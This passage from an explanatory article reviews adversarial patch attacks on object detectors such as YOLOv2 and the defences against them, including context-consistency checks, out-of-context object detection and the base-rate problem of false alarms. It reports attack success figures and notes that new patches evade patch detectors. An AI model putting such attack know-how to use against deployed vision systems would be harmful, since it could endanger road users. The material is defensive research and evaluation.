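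Mean average precision fell from 76.0 to 55.4 when each picture had its own patch, and from 76.9 to 56.2 when a single patch for each class was tested on new pictures. On KITTI's road scenes, average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people. The team added the patches digitally, so these figures don't measure how well a printed patch would work on a real road.

The patch's effect seems closer to the feature interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues described, in which pixels outside an object disturb its features, than to a violation of learned expectations about which things belong together. An out-of-place object, a white square, or random noise in the same corner barely affected the detector. A detector could therefore have accurate expectations about where trains appear and still be vulnerable to the patch.

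Saha and colleagues trained other versions of the detector to depend less on the surroundings. The table gives mean average precision with and without a patch.

| Detector | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Trained on pictures with out-of-place objects pasted in | 65.7 | 60.4 |
| Later layers restricted to a smaller area of the image | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Trained to limit influence from outside the object's box | 76.1 | 64.8 |

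The restricted detector was immune to the patch but lost 17 points on unaltered photographs. Some of that loss probably comes from the lack of context, but the restriction also made the network less powerful.

The last version did best overall. During training, the program calculates how strongly each position in one of the network's layers affects the score of a detection, and scales these values, β, so that they add up to 1. It then adds a term to the loss:

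L = −Σ βᵢⱼ, summed over positions (i, j) inside the object's box

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when all the influence comes from inside the box. The method lost 0.8 points on unaltered photographs and gained 8.6 under attack. The researchers attacked each detector separately, which is a harder test than reusing patches designed for the original. The improved detector still lost 11 points to the patch.

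Detecting the patch itself was not a lasting defence. A separate network recognised 98 percent of the original patches but only 6 percent of new ones designed to avoid it, and the new patches were nearly as effective.

### Newer defences

Several more recent defences for vehicles check a label against other kinds of evidence. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, compares an object's label with how the object moves from frame to frame. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, reconstructs an object's parts and compares them with the reported label.

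In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) combine an object's texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects using a conditional random field, the type of model Rabinovich and colleagues used to choose labels that fit together. They report that the system recognised and corrected more than 99 percent of misclassified objects in tests on driving datasets and a simulator, and they also tried it on a Tesla Model 3. They describe it as "not bulletproof" against attackers who know about the defence.

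The 99 percent figure doesn't show how much relations between objects contributed. Yu and colleagues argue that physical properties are hard to fake because an attacker would have to make extensive changes in three dimensions over time. A car with a video camera can use that protection, but a program that receives a single photograph can't.

Other recent defences don't check the scene. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) has a vision-language model compare parts of an image with a collection of known adversarial patches. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four classifiers on a real speed limit sign with printed patches, photographed from four distances. The classifiers trained with the paper's new method gave 12 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6 for the ordinary versions. The test was very small, and the paper leaves for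 future work the case where attackers have direct access to the deployed network.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on robots, recommends testing every defence both against attackers who adapt to it and on ordinary tasks. In its example, a robot obeys its limits on force and speed but carries a cup to a place the attacker has chosen. *ADC* showed that attacks can also pass context-consistency checks.

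### Honest photographs that look wrong

A boat on a trailer can trigger a context-consistency check even if nobody has altered the picture. Some researchers want to find such objects for their own sake, as Choi and colleagues did with their tree model. In *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) predict each object's class twice, once from its appearance alone and once with information from the other objects. They measure the difference between the two predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and treat a large difference as a sign that the object is out of context.

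They trained the system on ordinary COCO photographs and tested it on composites from their collection of 106,036, which includes animals indoors, food outdoors and objects enlarged two to five times. The AUC was 0.980 when the system received the true boxes and labels, 0.897 when it received only the true boxes, and 0.771 when it had to find the objects itself. An AUC of 0.771 means the system would score an ordinary object as more out of place than a misplaced one in about 23 percent of pairs. On Bomatter and colleagues' simulated homes, the AUC was 0.709 with true boxes and labels and 0.587 with true boxes alone.

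Even the score of 0.980 may be partly due to how the composites were made. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues ranked objects by how unsure a classifier was about them, which gave an AUC of 0.043. They conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide, but an AUC so far below 0.5 means the classifier was nearly always more confident about the pasted objects, and reversing the ranking would give 0.957 without any model of context. Perhaps the pasted objects were larger or clearer than the rest. In the simulated homes, where no one had pasted anything, the same baseline scored 0.402, so reversing it would have helped little.

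False alarms are also common in ordinary photographs. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs. They trained three small vision-language models to judge whether an object's size, location and accompanying objects were plausible. On 2,000 unaltered photographs, the models wrongly flagged 16.8 percent of objects for their size, 8.6 percent for their location and 13.0 percent for their accompanying objects. A program that raised an alarm whenever any of the three models flagged an object would do so for between 17 and 38 percent of these objects, depending on how much the errors overlapped. Yang and colleagues assumed that everything in an unaltered photograph belonged there, so a few of the flagged objects may really have been odd.

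Co-occurrence also doesn't show which of two clashing objects is the false one. If a picture contains only an apple and a generated traffic light, either could seem out of place. When an attack changed the label of a horse, Li and colleagues' check also wrongly flagged the untouched person beside it.

For this reason, Yang and colleagues used only size and location when they applied context to finding edited regions. They combined context with an existing forgery detector, which gave each pixel a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be fake. Wherever an object looked out of context, they multiplied the score by 5, capped at 1. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.1 in those places. An unedited object that looked out of context would then cause a false alarm only if the detector had already scored it above 0.1. The method improved the results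 of existing forgery detectors without retraining them.

### How many alarms would be attacks

Attacks are presumably rare in most uses, which makes even a small rate of false alarms a serious problem. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is an attack, and that a check catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other images. A million images would then contain 100 attacks, of which the check would catch 95. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless images. The share of alarms that are attacks is

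95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

or just under 1 percent. For half the alarms to be attacks, the check would have to flag only about one harmless image in 10,500. Alternatively, attacks would have to be much more common. If one image in 100 were an attack, about 49 percent of the alarms would be attacks.

Li and colleagues' results for 1,000 attacked stop signs allow a similar calculation with measured rates. The table again assumes 100 attacks in a million images.

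| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 | 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 74 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 93 | 99,990 | 0.09% |

Li and colleagues measured false alarms per region rather than per image. An image with many regions has more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the true share of alarms caused by attacks would probably be lower. A stricter threshold raises that share but misses nearly half the attacks.

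The effect of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a car that braked each time would be unusable. The car could instead check another sensor, which would be much less disruptive.

An alarm can also be useful when there is no attacker. Acharya and colleagues want to find out-of-context objects because a detector's predictions may be unreliable around them, so flagging a boat on a trailer is correct for their purpose. A wildlife project could send flagged pictures to a person for review, but a check that also flagged 17 percent of ordinary objects would create a lot of unnecessary work.
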